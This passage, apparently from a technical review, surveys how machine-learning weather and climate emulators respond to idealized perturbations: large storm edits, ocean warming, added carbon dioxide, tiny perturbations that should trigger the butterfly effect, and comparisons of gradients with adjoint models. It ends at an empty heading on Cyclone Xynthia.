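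The same test on the equator had mixed results. Air flowed straight toward the centre of the low and turned more slowly, to the right north of the equator and to the left south of it, as it should. Signals spread along the equator in both directions at about 20 m/s, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves. However, Hakim (2025) listed two faults in the webinar *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models*. The response was too localized and lacked long waves, and the solution jumped every three hours, with the largest jump at 24 hours. The jumps occur when the forecast switches between Pangu-Weather's separately trained networks, because their forecasts differ slightly.

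In the last experiment, on hurricanes, Hakim and Masanam varied the strength of the Atlantic low. Lows with a pressure anomaly of less than about 5 hPa did not intensify, and stronger ones intensified rapidly. Meteorologists expect such a threshold, because a weak low develops slowly and may leave favourable waters before it intensifies. One of the strong lows decayed without water vapour, which hurricanes need because they get their energy from the heat it releases as it condenses. The storms moved northwest around the subtropical high, and stronger ones took a more northerly track. Real storms do the same, because their rotation distorts the surrounding air into a pair of gyres that push them poleward.

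### How strong the evidence is

In the two-variable atmosphere, a change that preserved the relationships in the archive could not distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. The Pacific trough and the Atlantic low are such changes, because the regression gave them the winds, temperatures and humidity typical of those systems. ERA5 contains decades of Pacific storms, so a network that had learned only how storms usually develop could have produced much the same results.

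The height-only run is stronger evidence. A network that only filled in the fields that usually accompany a low would probably have produced wind along the contours in its first forecast. In Pangu-Weather, the air instead flowed inward first and turned later. Physics requires this sequence, which is only faintly visible in the archive's nearly balanced maps.

Removing all water vapour also breaks the relationships found in the archive, but an atmosphere without any is so far from the training data that the storm might have decayed because the input was unfamiliar. Runs with 10% and 25% less humidity would show whether the storm's growth weakens as humidity falls, but Hakim and Masanam report only complete removal.

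They describe the agreement in all four experiments as qualitative, "if not quantitative". They didn't run a physics-based model for comparison because, as Hakim explained in his webinar, such models are harder to start from artificial states, and their mountains, coastlines and surface fluxes inevitably differ from an emulator's. He said direct comparisons were still needed. He also called for developers to publish results from a standard set of physical tests along with forecast errors, because emulators with similar errors may differ on those tests.

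Hakim and Masanam also tested only one emulator, and it doesn't behave well on every kind of input. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added random noise, with a standard deviation as large as the variables' own, to the starting states of five emulators and compared the resulting forecasts with those from the clean states. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled on physically unrealistic fields, and the noise severely disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast. The real atmosphere never receives such noise, so the test measures stability more than knowledge of physics, but it does show that emulators with similar forecast skill can react very differently to the same change.

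*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes an idealized test of AIFS Waves, a version of AIFS that forecasts ocean waves together with the weather. Its developers set the whole ocean to calm, added patches of swell in regions without active weather, and ran the model forward. Swell is a good choice because its speed follows from a simple formula. In deep water, the energy of waves with period $T$ travels at $gT/4\pi$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so 15-second swell covers about 1,000 kilometres a day. The developers, who cite Hakim and Masanam as a precedent, conclude that the model captures key physical processes. They also note that AIFS Waves has no sea ice, so it cannot directly represent how ice damps waves.

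Another kind of test replaces part of the forecast while the emulator is running. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) applies this test to FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast. OSSE stands for "observing system simulation experiment", which meteorologists use to test the value of hypothetical observations. The researchers overwrite some predicted fields with the corresponding ERA5 fields before the next step and measure how the forecast errors change. If an emulator has learned how variables depend on one another, correcting one field should improve others. They found that the strength of this coupling differed between the tropics and higher latitudes, and with atmospheric and surface conditions.

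### Checks that perturb nothing

Many studies with similar titles examine the physics of ordinary forecasts. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, studied Bris, a Norwegian emulator with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometres over northern Europe. They took its forecasts of Poly, a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023, and measured how far they departed from several balances. One was hydrostatic balance, in which the weight of each layer of air matches the pressure difference across it. Their measure was

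$$\delta = \frac{d\Phi - d\Phi_{\mathrm{HB}}}{d\Phi},$$

where $d\Phi$ is the forecast thickness of a layer, expressed as a difference in geopotential, and $d\Phi_{\mathrm{HB}}$ is the thickness that balance implies for the layer's temperature and humidity. Real storms depart from balance too, so Pasquini and colleagues compared Bris with a physics-based model at the same resolution. They found that Bris disrupted several balances unrealistically, mainly because fine-scale noise in its output produced false gradients.

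Such a failure is evidence of a real defect, but a pass would be little evidence that the emulator had learned the right causes. The wrong emulator in the two-variable example keeps the wind at exactly twice the height in every forecast that starts from a balanced state, so it would pass a balance check. For the same reason, Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, go beyond their evidence in suggesting that emulators learn how physical processes are related. They compared ordinary hurricane forecasts from four emulators with observations and found track errors under 200 kilometres after four days, winds that were always too weak, and realistic warm cores.

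Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles Hakim and Masanam's but perturbs nothing. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, they studied NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the equations of air motion with learned components for everything else. They started it from the real weather on 526 occasions when a winter cyclone had formed over the western North Pacific. Its average 500 hPa pattern correlated with the observed one at more than 0.8 for four days, though by day three its storms were 50 to 63% too large and strong. These numbers are more precise than any in Hakim and Masanam's paper, but they measure forecast skill on natural states. In another experiment, Chen, Leung and colleagues did perturb NeuralGCM by warming the ocean.

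### Warming one patch of ocean at a time

Experiments that change sea surface temperature come closest to having a quantitative reference to compare against. Climate emulators such as ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI, predict the atmosphere from its current state and a prescribed map of sea surface temperature, so an experimenter can edit the map directly.

When the sea surface warms, the amount of extra energy the planet loses to space depends on where the warming happens. Warming the western tropical Pacific heats the upper air over much of the tropics. This makes the air over the cooler eastern Pacific more stable, so more low cloud forms there and reflects more sunlight. Warming the eastern Pacific breaks up the low cloud there, so the planet absorbs more sunlight.

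To measure this, researchers warm one patch of ocean, run the atmosphere for ten years and subtract a control run. Then they repeat the procedure for the next patch. They call the result a Green's function, a mathematical term for the response to a source at one point. The standard protocol uses 109 patches and changes each by 2 K at its centre, first up and then down. The sensitivity to patch $p$ is

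$$S_p = \frac{\Delta R_p}{\langle \Delta T_p \rangle},$$

where $\Delta R_p$ is the change in the global average of net downward radiation at the top of the atmosphere and $\langle \Delta T_p \rangle$ is the change in sea surface temperature averaged over the ice-free ocean. A tropical patch of 2 K raises that average by only about 0.016 K. A radiation change of 0.2 watts per square metre, which is no larger than the usual difference between one year and the next, therefore corresponds to a sensitivity of about 12 watts per square metre per kelvin. Runs have to last many years to separate such an effect from noise.

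*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes, 2025) applies the protocol to three versions of ACE and compares the results with those of five physics-based models. ACE2-ERA5, trained on ERA5, produced a map with the right general pattern, including negative responses in the western Pacific and positive ones in the subtropical east, but with weaker local effects. A version trained on output from the climate model EAMv2 also produced the right general pattern. A version trained on output from a weather model produced a noisy map with the wrong sign in places such as the subtropical eastern Pacific, and longer runs did not help.

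They then multiplied the sensitivities by the observed sea temperatures and summed the products to estimate how radiation should have changed since 1870. Physical reasoning suggests that $R$ should have fallen as the planet warmed, but the estimate from ACE2-ERA5 did not fall. A mismatch with the five physics-based models doesn't prove that the emulator is wrong, because those models also differ from one another and no one can observe the true sensitivities.

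Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, trained ACE2 on a simulation of 1970–2020 by the physics-based model EAMv3 and ran the sea surface temperature patch experiments on both models. Because ACE2 was trained to imitate EAMv3, EAMv3's response was the correct answer by definition. The full set of experiments would take 331 days on EAMv3 and 2.3 days on ACE2 with one graphics processor.

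The emulator's control run absorbed 1.8 watts per square metre more than EAMv3's, and subtracting each model's own control removed most of this bias. For three patches Wu and colleagues examined closely, the emulator reproduced the regional pattern of the radiation change well, even though it has no cloud variables. The global average change is harder to get right because regional gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving less than 0.5 watts per square metre for each of these patches. For a patch in the western tropical Pacific, the emulator's error in the global average was 0.4 watts per square metre, close to that upper limit.

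Across all patches, the two sensitivity maps had a correlation of 0.53, so they shared only about 28% of their variance. The differences exceeded the noise for many tropical patches and were largest in the eastern Pacific between the equator and 20°N. Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years of natural sea temperatures contain too few distinct patterns to determine the effect of each patch. The two-variable archive had a more extreme version of this problem. Wu and colleagues don't yet recommend replacing the physics-based model with the emulator in these experiments.

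Computing such a map from gradients takes less computation, but it can give very different numbers. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) found sensitivities in the Pacific ten to a hundred times larger than those from the patch protocol.

### Warming the whole ocean

Raising the sea temperature uniformly is a simpler intervention, and physics-based models broadly agree on the result. In seven of them, when the sea is warmed by 4 K, each kelvin of ocean warming raises the global average near-surface temperature by 1.05 K and rainfall by 3.4%. Land warms more than the ocean in such experiments.

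An emulator can be accurate on historical climate and still get the sign of this response wrong. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes ACE2-SHiELD, an emulator trained on a physics-based simulation driven by historical sea temperatures. It accurately reproduces the historical climate, including periods held out of training, but predicts that land cools when the ocean warms uniformly. Another emulator, CAMulator, responds plausibly to 2 K of ocean warming, but its response appears too weak at 4 K (*CAMulator*, 2025).

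Chen, Leung and colleagues tested NeuralGCM with the same kind of warming and compared it with the seven physics-based models. Its near-surface temperature rose by 0.97 K per kelvin for 2 K of ocean warming, but by 0.75 K per kelvin for 4 K. Rainfall at 4 K rose by 4.1% per kelvin, about a fifth more than in the physics-based models. NeuralGCM's pattern of warming with height and latitude had a correlation of 0.62 with that of the physics-based models in the lower atmosphere, and 0.39 with levels above about 100 hPa included.

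The drop came largely from the lower stratosphere, where NeuralGCM cooled too much over the tropics. Over recent decades the surface has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, and ERA5 contains both trends. The stratospheric cooling comes mainly from rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, not from warmer seas. NeuralGCM's training inputs included neither carbon dioxide nor ozone, so Chen, Leung and colleagues think it learned to associate surface warming with stratospheric cooling and applied that association when only the ocean had changed. They call the model's cooling "likely nonphysical". This is probably the clearest known case of a weather model using a correlation from observational data to predict the effect of an intervention.

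An ocean emulator did better on a smaller change. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* drove it with surface conditions from the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, which were new to the emulator but within the range of its training data. The emulator reproduced regional features of the upper-ocean temperature change, and its responses to the individual forcings added up to its response to all of them together. This additivity makes the response easier to trace to its causes, but an emulator whose responses are wrong could also be additive.

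### Adding carbon dioxide

In the real climate, carbon dioxide and sea temperature rise together, so it is hard for an emulator to separate their effects. ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple ocean, was trained on simulations of climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. According to *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, it fell short when carbon dioxide changed abruptly. A likely reason is that the training data paired each carbon dioxide level with the sea temperature of its settled climate, and an abrupt change breaks that link.

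*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* isolated the effect of carbon dioxide by keeping sea temperatures fixed. Condensation heats the atmosphere and radiation cools it, and the two roughly balance. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the cooling, so within about ten days there should be less condensation and therefore less rain. The version of ACE used has no carbon dioxide input, so the researchers connected it to a physics-based radiation code. At each six-hour step, the code calculated how much extra heating a higher concentration would cause, and the researchers added it to the emulator's temperatures. For a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the added heating was about 0.1 K a day in the lower atmosphere, the same rate as in Hakim and Masanam's tropical heating but spread over the whole globe.

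The original ACE did not respond correctly. It uses information from the entire globe to compute the rainfall at each point, and no day in its training data warms everywhere at once. Physics-based models compute rainfall from the single column of air above each location, so the researchers changed ACE to use only that column and its immediate neighbours, which can affect it within a six-hour step. They trained the new version on the same data. Averaged over 96 one-month runs, its changes in rainfall and evaporation matched those of EAMv2, the physics-based model that produced the training data, in both sign and size. The match was less close in some regions, such as South America, Africa, India and China, where EAMv2's rainfall increased more.

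The redesigned emulator could have matched EAMv2 for the wrong reasons, so the researchers also applied an idealized heating whose effect on rainfall they could calculate from first principles, without any model. The emulator passed this test too. Both versions were trained on the same data, so the change in network design explains why one responded correctly and the other did not.

The researchers propose that emulators should pass tests like this before anyone uses reanalysis-trained versions to simulate climate change. They could compare the emulator with EAMv2, the model that produced its training data, because they could rerun EAMv2 with more carbon dioxide. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere that way, so researchers have to compare emulators trained on ERA5, such as Pangu-Weather and ACE2-ERA5, with theory or with physics-based models, which have their own errors.

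## Tiny perturbations and the missing butterfly effect

The troughs and lows that Hakim and Masanam added to Pangu-Weather were large disturbances, and the emulator responded to them much as theory predicts. It does not respond as theory predicts when the disturbance is about a thousand times smaller than the errors in an ordinary analysis, the estimate of the present atmosphere from which a forecast starts.

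### How a tiny error spreads

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states drift apart. In a simple chaotic system the difference grows exponentially, so each halving of the initial error adds the same amount of forecast time. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from single thunderstorms to waves that circle the planet, and the small ones change fastest.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, draw on earlier simulations to describe three stages of error growth. Tiny differences between two runs first grow extremely fast where moist air rises and rain forms, and after 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two runs no longer resemble each other. Gravity waves and the outflow from cloud tops then carry the differences outward, and the winds adjust toward geostrophic balance. Finally, the balanced differences grow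 more slowly until even the planetary waves differ. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that this process, the butterfly effect, makes even the largest scales unpredictable after about two weeks, however small the initial error.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is finite. At scales below about 400 kilometres, the kinetic energy of observed winds falls with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-5/3}$. Typical wind speeds at size $L$ are then proportional to $L^{1/3}$, and the time that an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to $L/L^{1/3} = L^{2/3}$. Suppose an error needs about one turnover time to spread to motions twice as large. Each step then takes $2^{-2/3} \approx 0.63$ times as long as the next one up. If the last step takes a time $\tau$, an error that starts at an arbitrarily small scale needs only

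$$\tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau .$$

If the energy kept falling as $k^{-3}$ at smaller scales, as it does at larger ones, every step would take the same time and there would be no limit.

### Difference kinetic energy

To measure how fast forecasts separate, researchers run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and compute the difference kinetic energy

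$$\mathrm{DKE} = \operatorname{var}(u) + \operatorname{var}(v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the runs at each point. With just two runs, and the usual sample variance, this equals $\tfrac12[(u_1-u_2)^2 + (v_1-v_2)^2]$, the kinetic energy per kilogram of the wind difference. DKE stops growing, or saturates, when the runs are as different as unrelated days.

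Because DKE is a squared quantity, a perturbation a thousand times smaller starts with a million times less of it. If DKE grows by a fixed factor $g$ each day, it takes

$$T = \frac{\ln(D^*/D_0)}{\ln g}$$

days to get from its initial value $D_0$ to a level $D^*$ at which the forecast is useless. With $g = 2$, shrinking the perturbation a thousandfold adds $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 days. Shrinking it another thousandfold adds 20 more. In a model with the butterfly effect, early growth speeds up as $D_0$ shrinks, so the gains dwindle to nothing.

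### Pangu-Weather against a physics-based model

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They started both models from 26 June 2021, when thunderstorm activity over North America was strong. They took five perturbations from ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its analysis and added them at full strength in one set of runs and at 0.1% in another. They ran ICON on a 20-kilometre grid and, for the tiny perturbations, also on a 2.5-kilometre grid, which is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. The 2.5-kilometre experiment took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for each Pangu-Weather experiment.

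After three days, the error in the upper-level wind was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment, so forecast accuracy did not distinguish the models.

With full-strength perturbations, errors also grew at similar rates in ICON and Pangu-Weather. DKE grew by a factor of about 1.7 a day in ICON and, after falling on the first day, 2.2 a day in Pangu-Weather. Maps of where the runs differed had a correlation of 0.56 between the two models.

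With perturbations scaled to 0.1%, DKE in ICON grew rapidly within hours and settled to the ordinary rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather it grew by a factor of only 3.1 over the three days, much as it had at full strength, and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. The correlation between the two models' maps fell to 0.06. Pangu-Weather's maps for tiny and full-strength perturbations had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.21 for ICON, where different processes drive the growth at the two strengths.

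### Six emulators and a false pass

For the 2026 study, Selz and Craig added five emulators with different designs: Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast, a Google DeepMind emulator that turns random noise into a forecast. GenCast produces different forecasts from the same starting state, so they fixed its random seed to ensure that any difference between runs came from the perturbation or the computation itself. They also ran ICON on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 kilometres.

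They checked six features of the butterfly effect, and the emulators fell into two groups.

| Feature, starting from 0.1% perturbations | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth of DKE | about 100,000-fold in 12 hours at 2.5 km, less on coarser grids | slow, or a slight fall | faster than normal, by varying amounts |
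| Where the runs differ | where it rains | not tied to rain | evenly spread noise |
| Correlation with the pattern in ECMWF's operational ensemble | about 0.2 | above 0.5 | varies widely |
| Scale of the largest differences | jumps to the smallest scales | moves to larger scales | some shift to smaller scales |
| Share of growth due to diverging winds | over 50% | 30–40% | varies, but under 50% |
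| Limit on predictability | 12–13 days | none | about 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear for the others |

Selz and Craig found the limit by running ensembles for 45 days from ten perturbation sizes between 100% and 0.1%. They counted a forecast as useless once DKE reached a quarter of its saturated value. For this test they ran ICON only on the three coarser grids, because the finest needed too much computing time.

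The early growth came from the computer. When Selz and Craig moved the models from graphics processors to ordinary ones, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost the growth entirely, and GraphCast's DKE fell by a factor of about five. GraphCast had come closest to ICON, so it would have passed a test of early growth alone. Emulators on graphics processors use reduced numerical precision, and the rounding errors can exceed a 0.1% perturbation. The first premise of the argument from intervention, that only the intended thing changed, was therefore false, because the hardware added a larger disturbance than the experimenters did.

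Repeating a run from an identical starting state can reveal this problem, since the two outputs should not differ. The noise was also recognizable from where the differences appeared and from their growth at small scales, which stopped at a level at least ten times too low for physical saturation.

### Running the weather backward

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the earlier state from the later one, using the same data and design as for forecasting.

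Running a system with friction and mixing backward in time should be practically impossible over many steps. In heat conduction, the simplest example, a temperature ripple with wavenumber $k$ fades as $e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$, where $\kappa$ is the diffusivity, so running time backward makes it grow as $e^{+\kappa k^2 t}$. Tiny errors at small scales grow fastest. A physics-based model integrated backward blows up for the same reason.

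The emulators remained numerically stable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues counted a prediction as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6. By this measure, their network trained on ERA5 was useful for 9.1 days forward and 6.5 days backward. Networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, also predicted the past with skill, but the gap between forward and backward skill was larger. None of these networks showed the butterfly effect in either direction, while PlaSim itself and ICON did.

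Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether emulators learn weather the way one might learn a film, which can be played backward as easily as forward. They reject this idea, partly because the past is consistently harder to predict than the future and partly because of dynamical tests like Hakim and Masanam's. Still, emulated weather is much closer to reversible than real weather.

To find the cause, they used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations whose exact solution a computer can generate. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss, six to predict forward in time and six to predict backward. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all of them, and each network's time step was one, five or ten solver steps.

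Like weather emulators, the networks trained on slow variables with long steps forecast well, predicted the past and lacked the butterfly effect. The networks trained on all variables at the shortest step showed rapid growth from tiny perturbations and blew up when run backward, as the true equations do. Their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. The first kind of network forecast better because errors in its slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Without the fast variables, the network learns their average effect and avoids the errors they would add to the slow ones.

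Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own. The useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, while tiny perturbations grew faster, closer to the rate in ICON. Earlier studies missed this because nobody had run the 1-hour and 3-hour networks continuously.

The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 one. A 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to build up, and the fast growth could partly be instability. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge instabilities near the poles and left latitudes beyond 60° out of their main comparison. They also found that the growth was not necessarily strongest where it rained and that the 1-hour network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. They call the behaviour "butterfly-like" for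 these reasons. In Lorenz 96 they could separate learned fast growth from instability, because networks trained on the slow variables alone mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

### Emulators that generate their own spread

Newer emulators produce ensembles by design, and their developers train them so that the spread matches the real uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with four of these emulators: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the ensemble version of AIFS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. The study used 50 forecasts per model from the same day in June 2021 and calculated DKE separately for different wavelengths.

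At wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and more, all four emulators matched the physics-based ensemble after about 12 hours, and the spread moved toward larger scales with time, as expected. At about 400 kilometres, the physics-based ensemble, AIFS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast were all saturated from the start, so their spread could not grow quickly. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of that spread and should have caught up quickly, but its DKE fell for a few hours and then levelled off too low.

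Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues conclude that these emulators struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from NeuralGCM. They also did not perturb anything by hand. The spread comes mostly from random numbers inside the emulators, so the results describe the forecast distribution rather than the response to a known small change.

### Why the butterfly effect is missing

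Emulators produce smooth fields, but this alone does not explain the failure. Pangu-Weather, for example, has a grid spacing of about 25 kilometres but damps structures smaller than about 500 kilometres. Selz and Craig tested whether coarse resolution was the cause by running ICON on an 80-kilometre grid, which made its winds about as smooth as those of most emulators. ICON still showed the six features, at least roughly, because its equations for unresolved thunderstorms respond to small changes.

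Selz and Craig instead blame the errors in the training data. ERA5 and the ECMWF analyses differ from the true atmosphere by far more than a 0.1% perturbation, and in the limit of perfect training a network returns the average outcome over all the true states that might lie behind an analysis. An imaginary system with one number shows the effect. Let the true rule be

$$F(y) = y + \sin 5y,$$

and let each recorded value $x$ be the true value plus a random error with standard deviation 1. If all true values are about equally likely beforehand, the network with the smallest expected squared error is

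$$N(x) = x + e^{-12.5}\sin 5x \approx x .$$

The averaging has removed the wiggle, and more data with the same errors would not bring it back. When the state is raised from 0 to 10, the true response is 9.74 and the network's is 10, an error of about 3%. When it is raised from 0 to only 0.001, the true response is 0.006 and the network's is 0.001.

This network's small response is correct for its task. A recorded value that is higher by 0.001 is almost no evidence that the true state differs, so the forecast should hardly change. An experimenter makes a mistake by treating the edit as a change to the real system. The same ambiguity between observing and intervening arises when someone adds umbrellas to a story in a language model's prompt.

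Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead conclude that the common cause is the small and fast scales missing from the training data. Their PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data contain no observation errors, yet the networks trained on them still lacked the butterfly effect. In Lorenz 96, a squared-error loss did not prevent fast growth when the data were complete. These experiments show that observation errors are not necessary for the failure, but such errors could still cause it in ERA5, which has both problems. Beucler and colleagues similarly attribute the weak or absent effect partly to the analyses.

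If either explanation is right, changing a model's design won't produce the butterfly effect while the data stay the same, and the results so far are consistent with this. Neither Aurora nor NeuralGCM reproduced the effect. Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with Pangu-Weather's 260 million, and its developers trained it on forecasts and climate simulations as well as analyses. NeuralGCM solves the equations of air motion directly.

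Selz and Craig suggest training a probabilistic emulator on physics-based ensembles that start from tiny perturbations, but they expect it to work only for the perturbation size in its training data. The emulator would also learn to imitate ICON rather than the atmosphere.

### Whether the failure matters

The missing butterfly effect probably doesn't matter for everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only when the initial uncertainty falls to about 10% of its present size. At today's level, errors grow directly on the scale of ordinary weather systems, which emulators simulate well. Small-scale errors may already spoil forecasts in rare situations, they add, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America or a hurricane turning into a mid-latitude storm.

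Hassanzadeh and colleagues go further, arguing that the failure is useful for forecasting large-scale weather because the same data that remove the butterfly effect also make emulators accurate. In the Lorenz 96 system, completing the data made forecasts worse, which supports their argument. They don't extend the claim to climate simulation, where the missing small scales may affect the long-term result.

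The emulators' missing butterfly effect is much more likely to be a real failure than a sign that the physics-based models share an error. In Lorenz 96, where the true equations are known, networks trained the way weather emulators are trained got the response to tiny perturbations wrong. The physics-based model ICON also gives similar results at four resolutions. The physics-based models could still be wrong, because nobody can observe the limit on predictability directly. As Selz and Craig (2023) explain, that would take an exact copy of the Earth with one small change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a numerical model doesn't by itself prove an emulator wrong, and Selz and Craig cite work by Vonich and Hakim that takes a different view from their own.

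### What a pass covers

Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network responds roughly as ICON does to perturbations as large as today's analysis errors, but for perturbations a thousandth of that size, its response differs from ICON's by five orders of magnitude. Hakim and Masanam used large perturbations, so their results provide no evidence about the response to small ones.

The divide between small and large perturbations is gradual, and finding it requires testing several sizes. In the ICON runs, the growth rate doesn't depend on the perturbation's size down to about 10%, but smaller perturbations grow faster, so emulators with a constant growth rate start to go wrong around there. Large perturbations can also be unsafe. For example, NeuralGCM warms less per degree of ocean warming at 4 K than at 2 K.

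The result also depends on the network, its time step and the processor it runs on. Selz and Craig, and Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, used a single starting date that favoured thunderstorms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues started from one date a month through 2020 and 2021 and found the same slow growth in the 24-hour network, so the failure isn't limited to that June day. The size of the perturbation matters most for gradients, which describe the response to an infinitely small change.

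## Comparing an emulator's gradients with physical adjoint models

Hakim and Masanam had to choose each disturbance before running it, so their results cover only a few kinds. A gradient covers every small disturbance at once, because it measures how strongly one forecast quantity depends on each number in the starting state. Meteorologists have computed such gradients from the equations of motion for decades, so an emulator's gradient can be compared with a physical one at every grid point.

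### Tangent linear and adjoint models

Let $F$ be a forecast model's rule for one step, and add a small change $\delta x_0$ to the starting state $x_0$. To first order, the next state changes by

$$\delta x_1 = M_0\,\delta x_0, \qquad M_0 = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Each column of the Jacobian matrix $M_0$ holds the response of the whole forecast to one input number. A tangent linear model is a program that carries a small change forward by multiplying it by $M_0$, then by the Jacobian $M_1$ at the next state, and so on.

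Forecasters often care about a single number $J$, such as the average wind energy over a bay. Its sensitivity to the starting state of an $n$-step forecast is

$$S = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = M_0^{\mathsf T} M_1^{\mathsf T} \cdots M_{n-1}^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n}.$$

An adjoint model evaluates this product from right to left. It starts with the gradient of $J$ with respect to the final state and multiplies by the transposed Jacobians from the last time step to the first. One backward run gives the sensitivity of $J$ to every input number. Perturbing the inputs one at a time would take a separate forecast for each, or roughly 70 million for Pangu-Weather.

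Weather agencies build adjoint models to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. In four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), a program adjusts the starting state until the forecast fits the observations from a window of several hours, and the adjoint model supplies the direction of each adjustment. Adjoint models are laborious to write, and some leave out the formulas for clouds, rain and radiation, which are strongly nonlinear.

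An emulator needs no separately written adjoint, because backpropagation does the same calculation. During training, the software works backward through the network to find how the forecast error depends on the weights. Holding the weights fixed and continuing back to the input gives $S$. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) explains that differentiating a network in forward mode gives its tangent linear model, and differentiating it in reverse mode gives its adjoint.

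*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) applied two standard tests to GraphCast's tangent linear and adjoint models. For a small perturbation, the tangent linear response should match the difference between forecasts run with and without the perturbation, and it did. For any vectors $\delta x$ and $\lambda$, $(M\delta x)\cdot\lambda$ should equal $\delta x\cdot(M^{\mathsf T}\lambda)$, where $M$ is the tangent linear model and $M^{\mathsf T}$ its adjoint, and the two agreed to 15 digits. The tests confirm that the software returns GraphCast's own gradient, but they don't show whether that gradient matches the atmosphere's.

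### Two steps in the two-variable atmosphere

The imaginary atmosphere with a height $h$ and a wind $u$ is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. The true rule and the wrong emulator have the Jacobians

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $J$ be the height after two steps. The backward calculation starts from $(1, 0)$, because $J$ depends only on the final height. Multiplying by $M^{\mathsf T}$ gives $(0.5, 0.2)$, and multiplying again gives $(0.25, 0.28)$. With $\hat{M}^{\mathsf T}$, the same steps give $(0.9, 0)$ and then $(0.81, 0)$.

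| Rule | Sensitivity to $h$ | Sensitivity to $u$ | Forecast of $h$ from $h=1$, $u=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Wrong emulator | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Emulator that gradient descent finds from zero weights | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The forecasts agree because $0.25 \times 1 + 0.28 \times 2 = 0.81$. The three sensitivities differ only by multiples of $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1, 2)$, the direction in which the archive's states vary. Training on balanced states therefore fixes only the part of the gradient along $(1, 2)$, and the network's design and the training procedure determine the rest. A comparison with an adjoint model can test that remaining part, which forecast scores on the archive can't do.

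### Cyclone Xynthia

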